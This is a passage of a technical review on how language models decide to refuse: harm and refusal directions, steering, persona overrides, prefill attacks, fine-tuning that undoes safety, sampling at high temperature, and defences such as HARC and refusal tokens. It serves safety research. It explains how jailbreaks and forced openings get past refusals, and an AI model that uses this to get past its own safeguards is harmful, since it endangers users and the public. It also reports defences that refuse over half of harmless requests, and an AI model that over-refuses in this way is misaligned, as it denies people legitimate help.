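Khindkar and Povarova also pushed activations along the harm direction while the model was responding to questions about its hidden instructions. The model kept refusing, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random pushes of the same size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16. The test used only ten questions, and the word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from more formulaic refusals. Still, a direction that helps cause refusals can also influence the reason the model gives for them.

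### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (a small network) then processes each token's activation separately. Each part adds its output to the token's activation, which passes up through the layers.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured what the two parts contribute in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the assistant made from it by further training. To measure support for refusal, they converted the running activation into a score *z* for every word in the vocabulary and computed

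*R* = log Σ exp(*z* of refusal words) − log Σ exp(*z* of compliance words).

An update that raises *R* by 1 multiplies the odds of a refusal word against a compliance word by about 2.7. The researchers recorded how much more each update raised *R* for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

In all 36 models, harmfulness was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates, especially in early layers. In every assistant, though, MLP updates contributed more to the refusal signal. Further training didn't make harmfulness easier to read overall, but it increased the MLP contribution in all 18 pairs of base model and assistant. It also shifted that contribution towards later layers. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of it in base models and 64% in assistants. So base models already distinguish harmful requests, and safety training mostly teaches them to act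 on the distinction.

The measure favours late layers because it treats every activation as if the model were about to choose a word, and early layers may represent refusal in some other form. A comparison of refusal words with 16 other word lists partly addresses this. In base models, MLP updates wrote refusal words about as strongly as words from the other lists, but in assistants about four times as strongly.

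Weng and colleagues also tested the link between the two parts by changing activations. They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones. At the last position before the answer, they replaced some of each harmless request's attention updates with those from its harmful partner. In a second run, they also reset selected later MLP updates to their original values. The table shows how many harmless requests each model refused when it answered without reasoning first.

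| Model | No change | Harmful attention updates | Same, with later MLP updates reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the models, information that attention had gathered by the end of the request changed whether the model refused, and most of that effect passed through later MLP layers. Resetting attention updates in the same later layers removed at most 19% of the shift in *R*. The choice of MLP layers seems to matter less, since a random set in Gemma4-12B blocked almost as much of the shift as the chosen one. Qwen3.5-9B is a clear exception to the effect on refusal, and the researchers offer no explanation beyond differences between architectures.

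Attention can't be essential to this process, because Falcon-Mamba has none. Its harm signal appears in the component that sets how much each token adds to the model's running memory, and in the output of the block that mixes tokens. In both designs, the signal becomes readable where the network combines information from different tokens.

### An early push that fades

Kompella and Mahajan traced what happens between the separate layers that hold the harm and refusal signals in Sarvam-30B, the model for English and Indian languages. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer's MLP consists of many small networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The researchers added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass and measured the log-probability of a refusal token at successive layers. The addition raised it by 1.70 at layer 10, making the token about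 5.5 times as likely, but by only 0.62 at layer 14. At the output, the token was slightly less likely than without the addition.

When Kompella and Mahajan instead repeated the push at every token the model generated, 65% of harmful answers became refusals, compared with about 13% for a random push of the same size. They conclude that the model carries out its decision over the course of generation rather than in a single pass.

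That seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues, who changed refusals with one intervention at one position. The results probably differ because Sarvam-30B reasons before it answers. The token after the request begins its reasoning, so a refusal word is unlikely there anyway, while a repeated intervention can change the reasoning. Weng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B reasoned first, replacing attention updates at the start of the answer barely changed how many harmless requests they refused (from 7 to 9 for Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 9 for Gemma4-12B). Kompella and Mahajan acknowledge that their account may not hold for models that don't reason.

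In the last layer of Sarvam-30B, the experts pushed towards refusal and attention pushed against it. Halving the attention output turned 54% of harmful answers into refusals and affected only one of 35 harmless requests. Doubling the experts' output damaged the model's writing instead. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model, a late block of experts also pushed towards refusal, and an attention block pushed against it with equal strength. These results match the division of labour that Weng and colleagues describe, but also show that attention can work against refusal.

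The comparison between languages is good evidence that recognising harm isn't the same as deciding to refuse. In its middle layers, Sarvam-30B represents harm along nearly the same direction in English and five Indian languages, with cosines of about 0.9, yet it refuses less reliably in the Indian languages. The sets of experts most associated with harm in English and in the Indian languages overlap considerably at layer 11, but hardly at all in the last layer.

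Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their use of the same name for different directions:

| Study and its name for the direction | What the researchers compared | Effect of pushing along it |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, "refusal" | Harmful and harmless requests, at the template tokens | Models refuse harmless requests |
| Zhao and colleagues, "harmfulness" | Harmful and harmless requests, at the last instruction token | Models refuse, and judge harmless requests harmful |
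| Zhao and colleagues, "refusal" | Refused and accepted requests, at the last template token | Models refuse, but mostly don't change their judgement |
| Kompella and Mahajan, "harm" | Harmful and harmless requests, while the model reads | Model refuses, if the push continues during generation |
| Kompella and Mahajan, "refusal" | Refusing and complying answers, at the verdict | At most one refusal in five trials |

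Kompella and Mahajan built their harm direction with the method that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. Kompella and Mahajan's "refusal" direction comes from a different comparison at a different moment, so its weak steering effect on Sarvam-30B doesn't contradict the 2024 result. Arditi and colleagues steered at all token positions, so their experiment can't show that steering only while the model reads the request would have been enough.

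### What can override the signal

Refusal also depends on the character the model is playing. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to be compliant with those when it was instructed to be the opposite. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. More than half of the new answers were incoherent, and the model actually complied in 42.2% of all answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

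The persona direction was far from the exact opposite of the refusal direction (their cosine in Llama was −0.18), so the persona push did not simply cancel refusal. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona push, left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layers 22 and 24, after the push, brought the rate back to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes a refusal and the persona then blocks its expression in the late layers.

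Their strongest evidence is weaker than it looks because the test mostly undid their own change. They added the persona direction at layer 20 and then removed it at the same layer, before any later layer could use it. Refusals returned to 96.8%, while removing a random direction did nothing. Removing the persona direction at layer 18 did not restore refusals, which is unsurprising because they hadn't added it yet. The early refusal push is also hard to interpret. The judge labeled 95.8% of the resulting answers as compliance, but another measure found almost no harmful detail in them, so the push may have disrupted the model in some other way.

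The experiments show that something added later can override an early push towards refusal, but not how often a persona does this in ordinary use.

Chua and colleagues looked for similar failures in successful jailbreaks by measuring both directions at the end of the request. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one attack weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, the pattern Zhao and colleagues had reported. A second attack, PAIR, did the reverse, and a third, CodeAttack, weakened both. Latent Guard uses only the harmfulness signal, so it should work best against the first attack.

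The refusal signal was active in the PAIR requests, but the model answered them anyway, which fits poorly with the view that the refusal direction is the decision. Chua and colleagues' own measurements for PAIR also don't support their claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The strength of the signal alone evidently doesn't determine whether the model refuses, at least in the layer where they measured it.

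Their training method, HARC, is meant to make the harmfulness and refusal signals appear together. Let *a* be the cosine between the model's activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and *b* the cosine between its activation at a later template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training penalty is max(0, *m* − *a*) + max(0, *m* − *b*), where *m* is a target value. With *m* = 0.5, a request with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, *a*) + max(0, *b*), which discourages both signals. HARC also applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, trains the model on explicit refusals, and limits changes to its behaviour on harmless requests.

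| Model | Average attack success | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

The most useful comparison is with ordinary refusal training, which used the same examples as HARC. HARC blocked more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests, so working on the two signals adds something that refusal examples alone don't. It is less clear whether the gain comes from linking the signals, because the penalty raises both *a* and *b* on harmful requests but has no term that connects them.

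HARC helped least against CodeAttack, whose success rate fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34% in Qwen. The researchers say this is because CodeAttack leaves almost no harm signal for the training to strengthen. They didn't test attacks designed against HARC. Someone who can retrain the model can undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples.

### Input, decision or record?

The harmfulness direction is best seen as an input to the decision to refuse. Pushing along it changes whether the model refuses, but models sometimes accept requests they represent as harmful. The direction exists in base models before any refusal training, and it remains after training that removes refusals. In Sarvam-30B, it is nearly the same in languages where the model refuses reliably and in languages where it doesn't.

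The direction at Sarvam-30B's verdict looks more like a record, since pushing along it does almost nothing.

The refusal direction at the end of the template comes closest to being the decision, because it tracks whether the model will refuse and has a strong causal effect on the outcome. But it doesn't fully determine that outcome. PAIR succeeded while the signal was active, Llama 2 often refused without the direction when it had its system prompt, and a late change to the persona overrode an early push. The direction probably adds strong support for refusal words, which later layers combine with other information.

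Weng and colleagues' attention-replacement experiments show that models that answer without reasoning do much of this combining before the first word. Their decision whether to refuse is therefore better described as a computation in the middle and late layers at the last few tokens of the prompt than as any single feature.

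## How much is settled by the first few words of the answer?

Refusals begin in very few ways. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gives "I" a probability of about 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests, but spreads probability over many tokens on harmless ones. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its other answers, which most often began with "The" (31%) or "To" (28%).

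These words may only reflect a choice that the model made while reading the request, so researchers test their influence by changing them.

### A refusal opening makes an untrained model look safe

Qi, Panda and colleagues did this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), using models that are now old. They gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, then repeated the test with the opening of a refusal already written for the model to continue. The table shows how many of the answers were harmful.

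| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, a sentence that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and base models have learned this pattern. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by raising the probability of the first few words of a refusal. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment.

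To see whether safety training had actually taken this shortcut, they compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. For position *k* of an answer *y* to a request *x*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions is

*Dₖ* = Σᵥ *p*_aligned(*v* | *x*, *y*_<*k*) · log [ *p*_aligned(*v* | *x*, *y*_<*k*) / *p*_base(*v* | *x*, *y*_<*k*) ],

where *v* runs over the vocabulary and *y*_<*k* is the answer before position *k*. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Suppose "I" and "The" are the only possible first tokens, and the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.2 while the chat model gives it 0.95. Then *D₁* = 0.95 log(0.95/0.2) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.8), or about 1.34. If the two models later give some token probabilities of 0.55 and 0.6, with one alternative, the divergence there is only about 0.005.

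The researchers computed the divergence along harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5. For both the Llama and the Gemma models, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had therefore barely changed what the models would write once a harmful answer was under way. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of these answers, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

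Shallow alignment also helps explain why safety training is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The updates changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens.

Some newer training methods also affect later tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a divergence on safety data that stays high after the first few words. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 (in log-probability).

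### Why training changes mainly the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this dependence on the first few words to the training material. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the answers the model itself produces, and a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised.

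That explains the lack of practice in refusing late, but not why training on a complete refusal, which may run to hundreds of tokens, should mostly change the first few. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces this to "autoregressive consistency", the general tendency of language models to continue whatever they have started.

The argument depends on how much each token contributes to training. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log *p* for every token of the example, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's raw score is *p* − 1. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of its answer, the slope has size 0.98. After "I cannot help with", the same model might give "that" a probability of 0.9, so the slope has size 0.1. The first word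 therefore contributes about ten times as much to the training update as the last one, because the base model can already complete a refusal once it has the opening words.

Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for ordinary fine-tuning and for a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They assume that the base model is almost certain of every token after some early position, and show that the tuned model's predictions at those later positions then stay close to the base model's through many small updates.

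Real refusals are less predictable than the proof requires. The researchers measured the probability of each next token for 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at about 0.5. They call this a soft version of their assumption. At 0.5, the slope is still half its maximum, and an answer has many more late tokens than early ones. Consistency therefore probably only weakens learning at late positions.

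An earlier account, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), offers a second reason. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parts of the network that handle those tokens receive a training signal from many positions at once. The two effects could easily add up, but the second would apply to any training text, however predictable.

If the first words matter only because the model stays consistent with what it has already written, a harmful passage should be just as effective in the middle of a refusal as at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat after some additional refusal training. The model produced harmful output 75.3% of the time when its turn began with 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and 76.6% of the time when the same number of tokens came after part of a refusal. So even a long refusal opening doesn't settle the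 outcome if someone else can write into the model's turn. In ordinary use only the model writes there, and the opening matters so much because the rest of the answer stays consistent with it.

### Where refusal fails after a forced opening

A forced opening exploits this tendency by placing compliant words at the start of the model's turn. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested more than 20 variants and found that the method still works on every major family of current open-weight models, although some large reasoning models partly resist the generic variants.

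*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) investigates where refusal fails. Forcing the opening words of the answer cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. In a closer check of 48 answers that weren't refusals, the model had complied in 45, giving coherent harmful content.

A probe at the last token of the request gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the requests that the model answered once its opening was forced, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The forced opening comes after that token, so it couldn't have changed the scores. The model had clearly represented these requests as harmful but still answered them.

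The harm signal still had some influence. Kwon also used a weaker forced opening, under which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The model was more likely to refuse requests with a stronger harm signal, while a request's length and number of alarming words did not predict refusal. So the usual forced opening seems to override the signal.

Kwon added activation vectors to different parts of the forced answer and counted how often refusal came back. One vector was the harm direction. The other represented the model's "refusing state" and was the average difference between the model's activations early in a normal refusal and early in a forced answer. Kwon computed this second vector from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others.

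| Vector added | Where in the answer | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
| Harm direction | First token only | 9% |
| Harm direction | First half | 42% |
| Harm direction | Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Harm direction | Whole answer | 41% |
| Refusing state | First token only | 13% |
| Refusing state | First half | 74% |
| Refusing state | Whole answer | 78% |
| Random vector as long as the refusing state | First half | 0% |

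In the harm-direction tests, the "whole answer" is only the forced words plus 18 generated tokens, and the first half is the forced words plus about seven of those tokens. This evidence suggests that the outcome depends on more than one word but less than a sentence.

The contrast between 42% and 6% depends on more than timing, because the second half never includes the forced words. In another test, the harm direction restored at most 3% of refusals when Kwon didn't apply it to those words. The direction seems to work by changing how the model represents the forced opening, and applying it to seven more tokens strengthens the effect.

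In Kwon's experiment, replacing all the activations at the start of the answer with those of an average harmful request restored 100% of refusals, but so did the control, which used the activations of an average harmless request. Any large disruption at that point breaks off the forced answer, and the model returns to refusing. The harm direction passed a fairer test, restoring 48% of refusals at one fixed setting, while 24 random directions of the same size averaged 14%. However, one of the random directions restored 60%, so part of the effect is still disruption.

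The evidence for the refusing state is stronger. The matching random vector had no effect, and the refusing state raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. The result also held in Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, where the refusing state restored 69% of refusals and a random vector restored 2%.

Another experiment tested whether safety-trained models have a special mechanism that the forced opening switches off. Kwon stopped the first few generated tokens from attending to the forced words. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon cut an equal amount of attention to other words. Kwon then made the same cut in the base version of the model, which had never learned to refuse. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% with the control cut. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave a similar result.

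The forced words thus keep the base model complying much as they do the safety-trained one, which is independent evidence for the consistency that Lyu and colleagues describe. Safety training adds a modest tendency toward refusal. When the cut lowered the probability of the compliant continuation, the safety-trained model shifted about eight times as much of the lost probability to refusal words as the base model did.

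Kwon also searched for a single direction that represents the decision. The 70 requests under the weaker opening suited this search because all were harmful and had the same opening, and only the outcome differed. The direction between the refused and the answered requests ranked a refused request above an answered one only 65% of the time, and pushing along it restored no refusals. A probe that could use all the activations did better, at about 85%. Removing any one attention head left every refusal in place.

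Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over many directions, but the refusing state that restored 74% of refusals is itself a single vector, computed by subtracting averages, the same way Arditi and colleagues compute a refusal direction. The failed search shows only that one comparison, based on 70 borderline cases, didn't yield a usable direction. In SmolLM2, another small model, a single direction predicted the decision about as well as a full probe.

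The main experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Forced openings also reduced refusals in two larger models, but less completely, from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3. In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B, cutting attention to the forced words did not clearly restore refusals. No one has run these tests on a frontier model.

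### Does the model lose track of the harm?

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, seem to contradict Kwon. They trained a probe on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat at the end of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, where it was over 98% accurate. When they applied the probe to later tokens, after a forced opening, its accuracy fell almost to chance. They conclude that the forced words overwrite the model's representation of harm, so that the later activations no longer reflect what the user asked for.

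Both measurements can be right because they come from different tokens. Kwon's probe reads activations at the end of the request, which can't be changed by a forced opening that comes later. The probe in *From Shallow to Deep* reads activations in the answer, which depend on the forced words.

The conclusion about lost awareness is harder to accept, because a probe trained at one position can fail at another where the same information takes a different form. In Kwon's measurements at the first position of the answer, the reading along the harm direction was 2.80 in a normal refusal, 0.22 after a compliant opening, and −0.82 after an opening that announced a fun fact. The request was equally harmful in all three cases, so the reading evidently depends heavily on which word is at that position.

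The model can also still access the request, and the harm signal there, through attention at any point in the answer. A more cautious reading of both studies is that this signal has little effect on the next word once the answer has begun to comply.

### When chance changes the opening

Random sampling can also make a model miss its usual refusal opening. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the refusal's first token, "I", has a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative has 0.05, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 0.81 and 0.19, so the model misses its refusal opening almost one time in five instead of one in twenty.

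Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 27 billion parameters on requests that each model refuses when it always takes the most probable token. At temperature 2, the models still refused these requests 91.9% of the time on average. But over ten tries, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer.

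The researchers' remedy relies on refusals being worded alike. Before sampling an answer at random, the model writes a test answer by taking the most probable token at each step. After every token, the software checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal. "I" could be, so the test continues, but "The" usually couldn't, so the software discards the test answer and samples normally. If the test answer keeps matching, the user receives it as the refusal.

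This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and increased the median response time by 2.2 to 4.3% for requests the model doesn't refuse. At least 98.1% of those requests still received an answer generated with normal random sampling.

A few tokens are enough because whether the model will refuse is effectively settled before it writes them. In all seven models, a simple probe at the last token of the request predicted almost perfectly whether the most probable answer would be a refusal. Refusals also open in very regular ways. Of 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to harmful requests, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I".

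Missing this opening by chance affects refusal much less than forcing the model to use a different one. At temperature 2, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to requests it would normally refuse departed from the usual wording within four tokens. About half of these, or roughly a fifth of all the answers, no longer matched any refusal opening on the list. But only 6.6% of answers on the same benchmark failed to be coherent refusals, so most of those that missed a familiar opening must have refused in some other way. The tendency to refuse that carries over from the request evidently survives a few unusual first words, at least when those words don't commit the model to helping.

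Refusal-Gated Decoding preserves whatever the model would most probably do, including its mistakes. A model should answer slightly over half of the test requests, so some of the refusals the method preserved were over-refusals. The method also doesn't prevent the model from answering a harmful request that it would have answered anyway.

### Giving refusal its own token

It is hard to tell from an ordinary first word whether a model is refusing, because "I" can also begin a helpful answer. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) measures refusal by adding up the first-token probabilities of known refusal openings, which someone has to list by hand. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to begin its response with a token that marks whether it is refusing.

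One study added two special tokens to the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B, one for refusing and one for responding. In the training data, the refuse token came before every refusal and the respond token before every other answer. About 10,000 of the examples were refusals, and about 1,000 were answers to requests that resembled the refused ones but deserved an answer. After training, the model first produces one of the two tokens and then usually writes a matching response.

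An operator can compare the probability of the refuse token with a threshold *T* of their choice. If the probability is above *T*, the software inserts the refuse token, and the model continues from there. Suppose the probabilities for three requests are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05. At *T* = 0.5 the system refuses only the first. At *T* = 0.2 it refuses the first two, and at *T* = 0.8 it answers all three. The operator can therefore change how cautious the model is without retraining it.

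Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refuse tokens, each for a different kind of request, such as unsafe requests, incomplete requests, and requests that treat the model as a person. The operator can then lower the threshold for some categories only. If the token for treating the model as a person has a probability of 0.15, the token for unsafe requests 0.05 and the respond token 0.8, the model would normally respond. Setting the threshold to 0.1 on the token for treating the model as a person makes the model refuse, because that token is the most probable of the refuse tokens and exceeds its threshold.

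In the main test, which used a separate refuse token for each category, a threshold of 0.1 on two categories raised refusals in those categories from 85.2% to 90.1% and from 85.6% to 93.6%. Wrongful refusals of similar-looking but answerable requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single refuse token for all categories, the same threshold raised wrongful refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate tokens are clearly better here, probably because a low threshold then affects only the categories where the model refuses too rarely.

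The token doesn't completely determine the answer. A language model that judged the answers counted 1,019 refusals and 29 responses after a refuse token, and 277 responses and 46 refusals after a respond token. About one in seven answers after a respond token was therefore a refusal. Many of the mismatches after a refuse token came from requests for a personal opinion, where the answering model said it had none and then gave a useful summary. The score isn't an accurate probability of refusal, so an operator has to choose *T* by testing.

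The tokens also made the model's choices more consistent, though this benefit was smaller. When each request was repeated five times, the model trained with the tokens made the same choice every time for 87% of requests, compared with 81% for a model trained without them. As with any opening, someone who could write the respond token into the model's turn could exploit it, and Jain and colleagues advise providers not to allow this.

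### Writing the decision out before the reply

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write an assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, before it writes its reply. The rationale is that if the first part of an answer governs the rest, developers should put an explicit decision there instead of a polite phrase. The first sentence of reasoning has a similar influence in one distilled reasoning model that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied.

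A written decision also makes training simple. Ma and colleagues used conversations known to be harmful or harmless, and rewarded the model when its decision in the last turn was correct. No judge had to read the reply. The software only checked that a reply existed, because otherwise the model could have earned its reward by writing "refuse" and stopping.

The table compares the original models, the same models instructed to use the new format, and models trained to use it. Safety is the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks. XSTest and XSB are sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

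| Model | Safe replies | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, format only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The models refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, which the paper too mildly describes as somewhat higher over-refusal. Competing defences trained on the same conversations also over-refuse. The safest of them on Llama-3.1-8B, X-Boundary, reached 86.3% safe replies and refused 50.3% of XSB.

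Several tests indicate that the written decision contributes to safety. In a version of the method that used an outside judge for the reward, Ma and colleagues removed the decision line and kept the assessment. Safety fell on every set of attacks, and on attacks written by people it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less, although over-refusal rose.

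They also overwrote the decision on 104 harmful requests and let the model write only the reply. With "refuse" in place, every reply was safe, even from untrained models, which had only been told to use the format. Qi and colleagues had found the same effect with "I cannot" in base models. With "comply" in place, the untrained models' safety collapsed, but the trained models remained far safer. Training had therefore changed how the models write the reply as well as what they decide, even though the reward depended only on the decision.

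The protection still weakens as the reply already contains more harmful text. When Ma and colleagues put the first few tokens of a harmful reply after a decision to refuse, the untrained models lost most of their safety. The trained Llama-3.1-8B resisted short passages well, but its resistance gradually declined as the passages got longer. Training helped Qwen3-8B only slightly, and with enough harmful text already written, the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

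## When does a model that reasons first settle on refusing?

A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before its answer, and it can commit to refusing at any point in that text. The reasoning can also lead it to answer a request it was initially going to refuse.

### Training a model to reason about its rules

OpenAI developed deliberative alignment to use this extra text in its o-series reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), earlier methods used safety rules only to label training examples, so models had to infer the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering.

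OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It adds the relevant rules to each request, has the model write a chain of thought and an answer, and filters the results with a second model that is given the rules. It then deletes the rules from the examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the rules to help score its output.

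In OpenAI's sample chain of thought, a user sends an encoded request for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recognises its purpose, goes through the policy and refuses. It could hardly have settled on refusing before it decoded the text, so when a request is disguised, a model can make the decision during its chain of thought. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning.

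Smaller models can learn this style of reasoning without becoming reliably safe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six student models on safety reasoning from seven teachers. When a student gave a harmful answer on one try, it often gave safe answers on more than half of eight tries at the same request, so the outcome depended on what the student happened to write on each try.

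### How much the chain changes the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured this dependence in four open models. DeepSeek made two of them by distillation, training a Llama model and a Qwen model on about 800,000 samples from its much larger R1. The third, Qwen3-8B, also learned to reason through distillation from a larger model. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment.

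The main dataset has 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five public benchmarks. For the comparison below, the researchers added 500 borderline requests because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of the original requests. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. A judge that couldn't see the reasoning scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help.

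The researchers then compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a request with the average standard deviation among answers that shared a chain. On a request about identity theft, the chain alone determined the outcome for DeepSeek's Llama model, almost exactly as in their invented two-chain example. The model's five chains had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the scores did not vary within any chain.

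| Model | Average score | Spread over all answers | Spread with the chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages somewhat exaggerate the effect of the chain, because a set of five answers tends to vary less than a set of 25 even when the chain makes no difference. For example, if one answer in ten fully complies regardless of the chain, the expected spread is about 0.28 over 25 answers and 0.17 over five, the same relative drop as Qwen3-8B's. But the drop for GPT-OSS-20B is far too large to explain this way, and every model had some requests where the chain almost completely determined the outcome.

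### When the first sentence is enough

Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled the chain sentence by sentence for 32 requests per model to find where in it these outcomes settle. These requests had an overall spread of at least 0.43 and an average spread within chains of at most 0.03. If every answer scored 0 or 1, an overall spread of at least 0.43 would mean that the model refused between about a quarter and three quarters of the time.

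In DeepSeek's Llama model, the variation fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually over the whole chain of thought.

The researchers next gave the Llama model different first sentences for the identity theft request and generated 15 continuations from each. The answers averaged 0.98 when the first sentence had the model trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it noted that someone was asking how to commit it. In DeepSeek's Qwen model, the same two sentences gave averages of 1.00 and 0.13.

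The other published examples show a similar but looser pattern. Chains of thought that began by describing the request as someone else's nearly always ended in refusal, while those that took up the task as the model's own had mixed outcomes. The first words of an answer have a similar effect in models that don't reason. The two DeepSeek models probably learned the pattern from R1, but the researchers didn't test R1.

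The choice of requests limits how far these results generalise. The researchers kept only requests whose outcome was undecided before the chain of thought and settled after it, so the experiment can only show how the outcome became settled. Such requests are uncommon for GPT-OSS-20B, whose average spread over all requests was just 0.045. The experiment doesn't show when that model settles on refusing the many requests it always refuses.

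Each model also had its own set of 32 requests. The published examples for the Llama model include identity theft and fake news meant to cause panic, while those for GPT-OSS-20B include a post arguing against surrogacy. So GPT-OSS-20B may have settled more gradually partly because its requests were more debatable. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches a model the form of deliberation without its full function, but they note that the models also differ in size.

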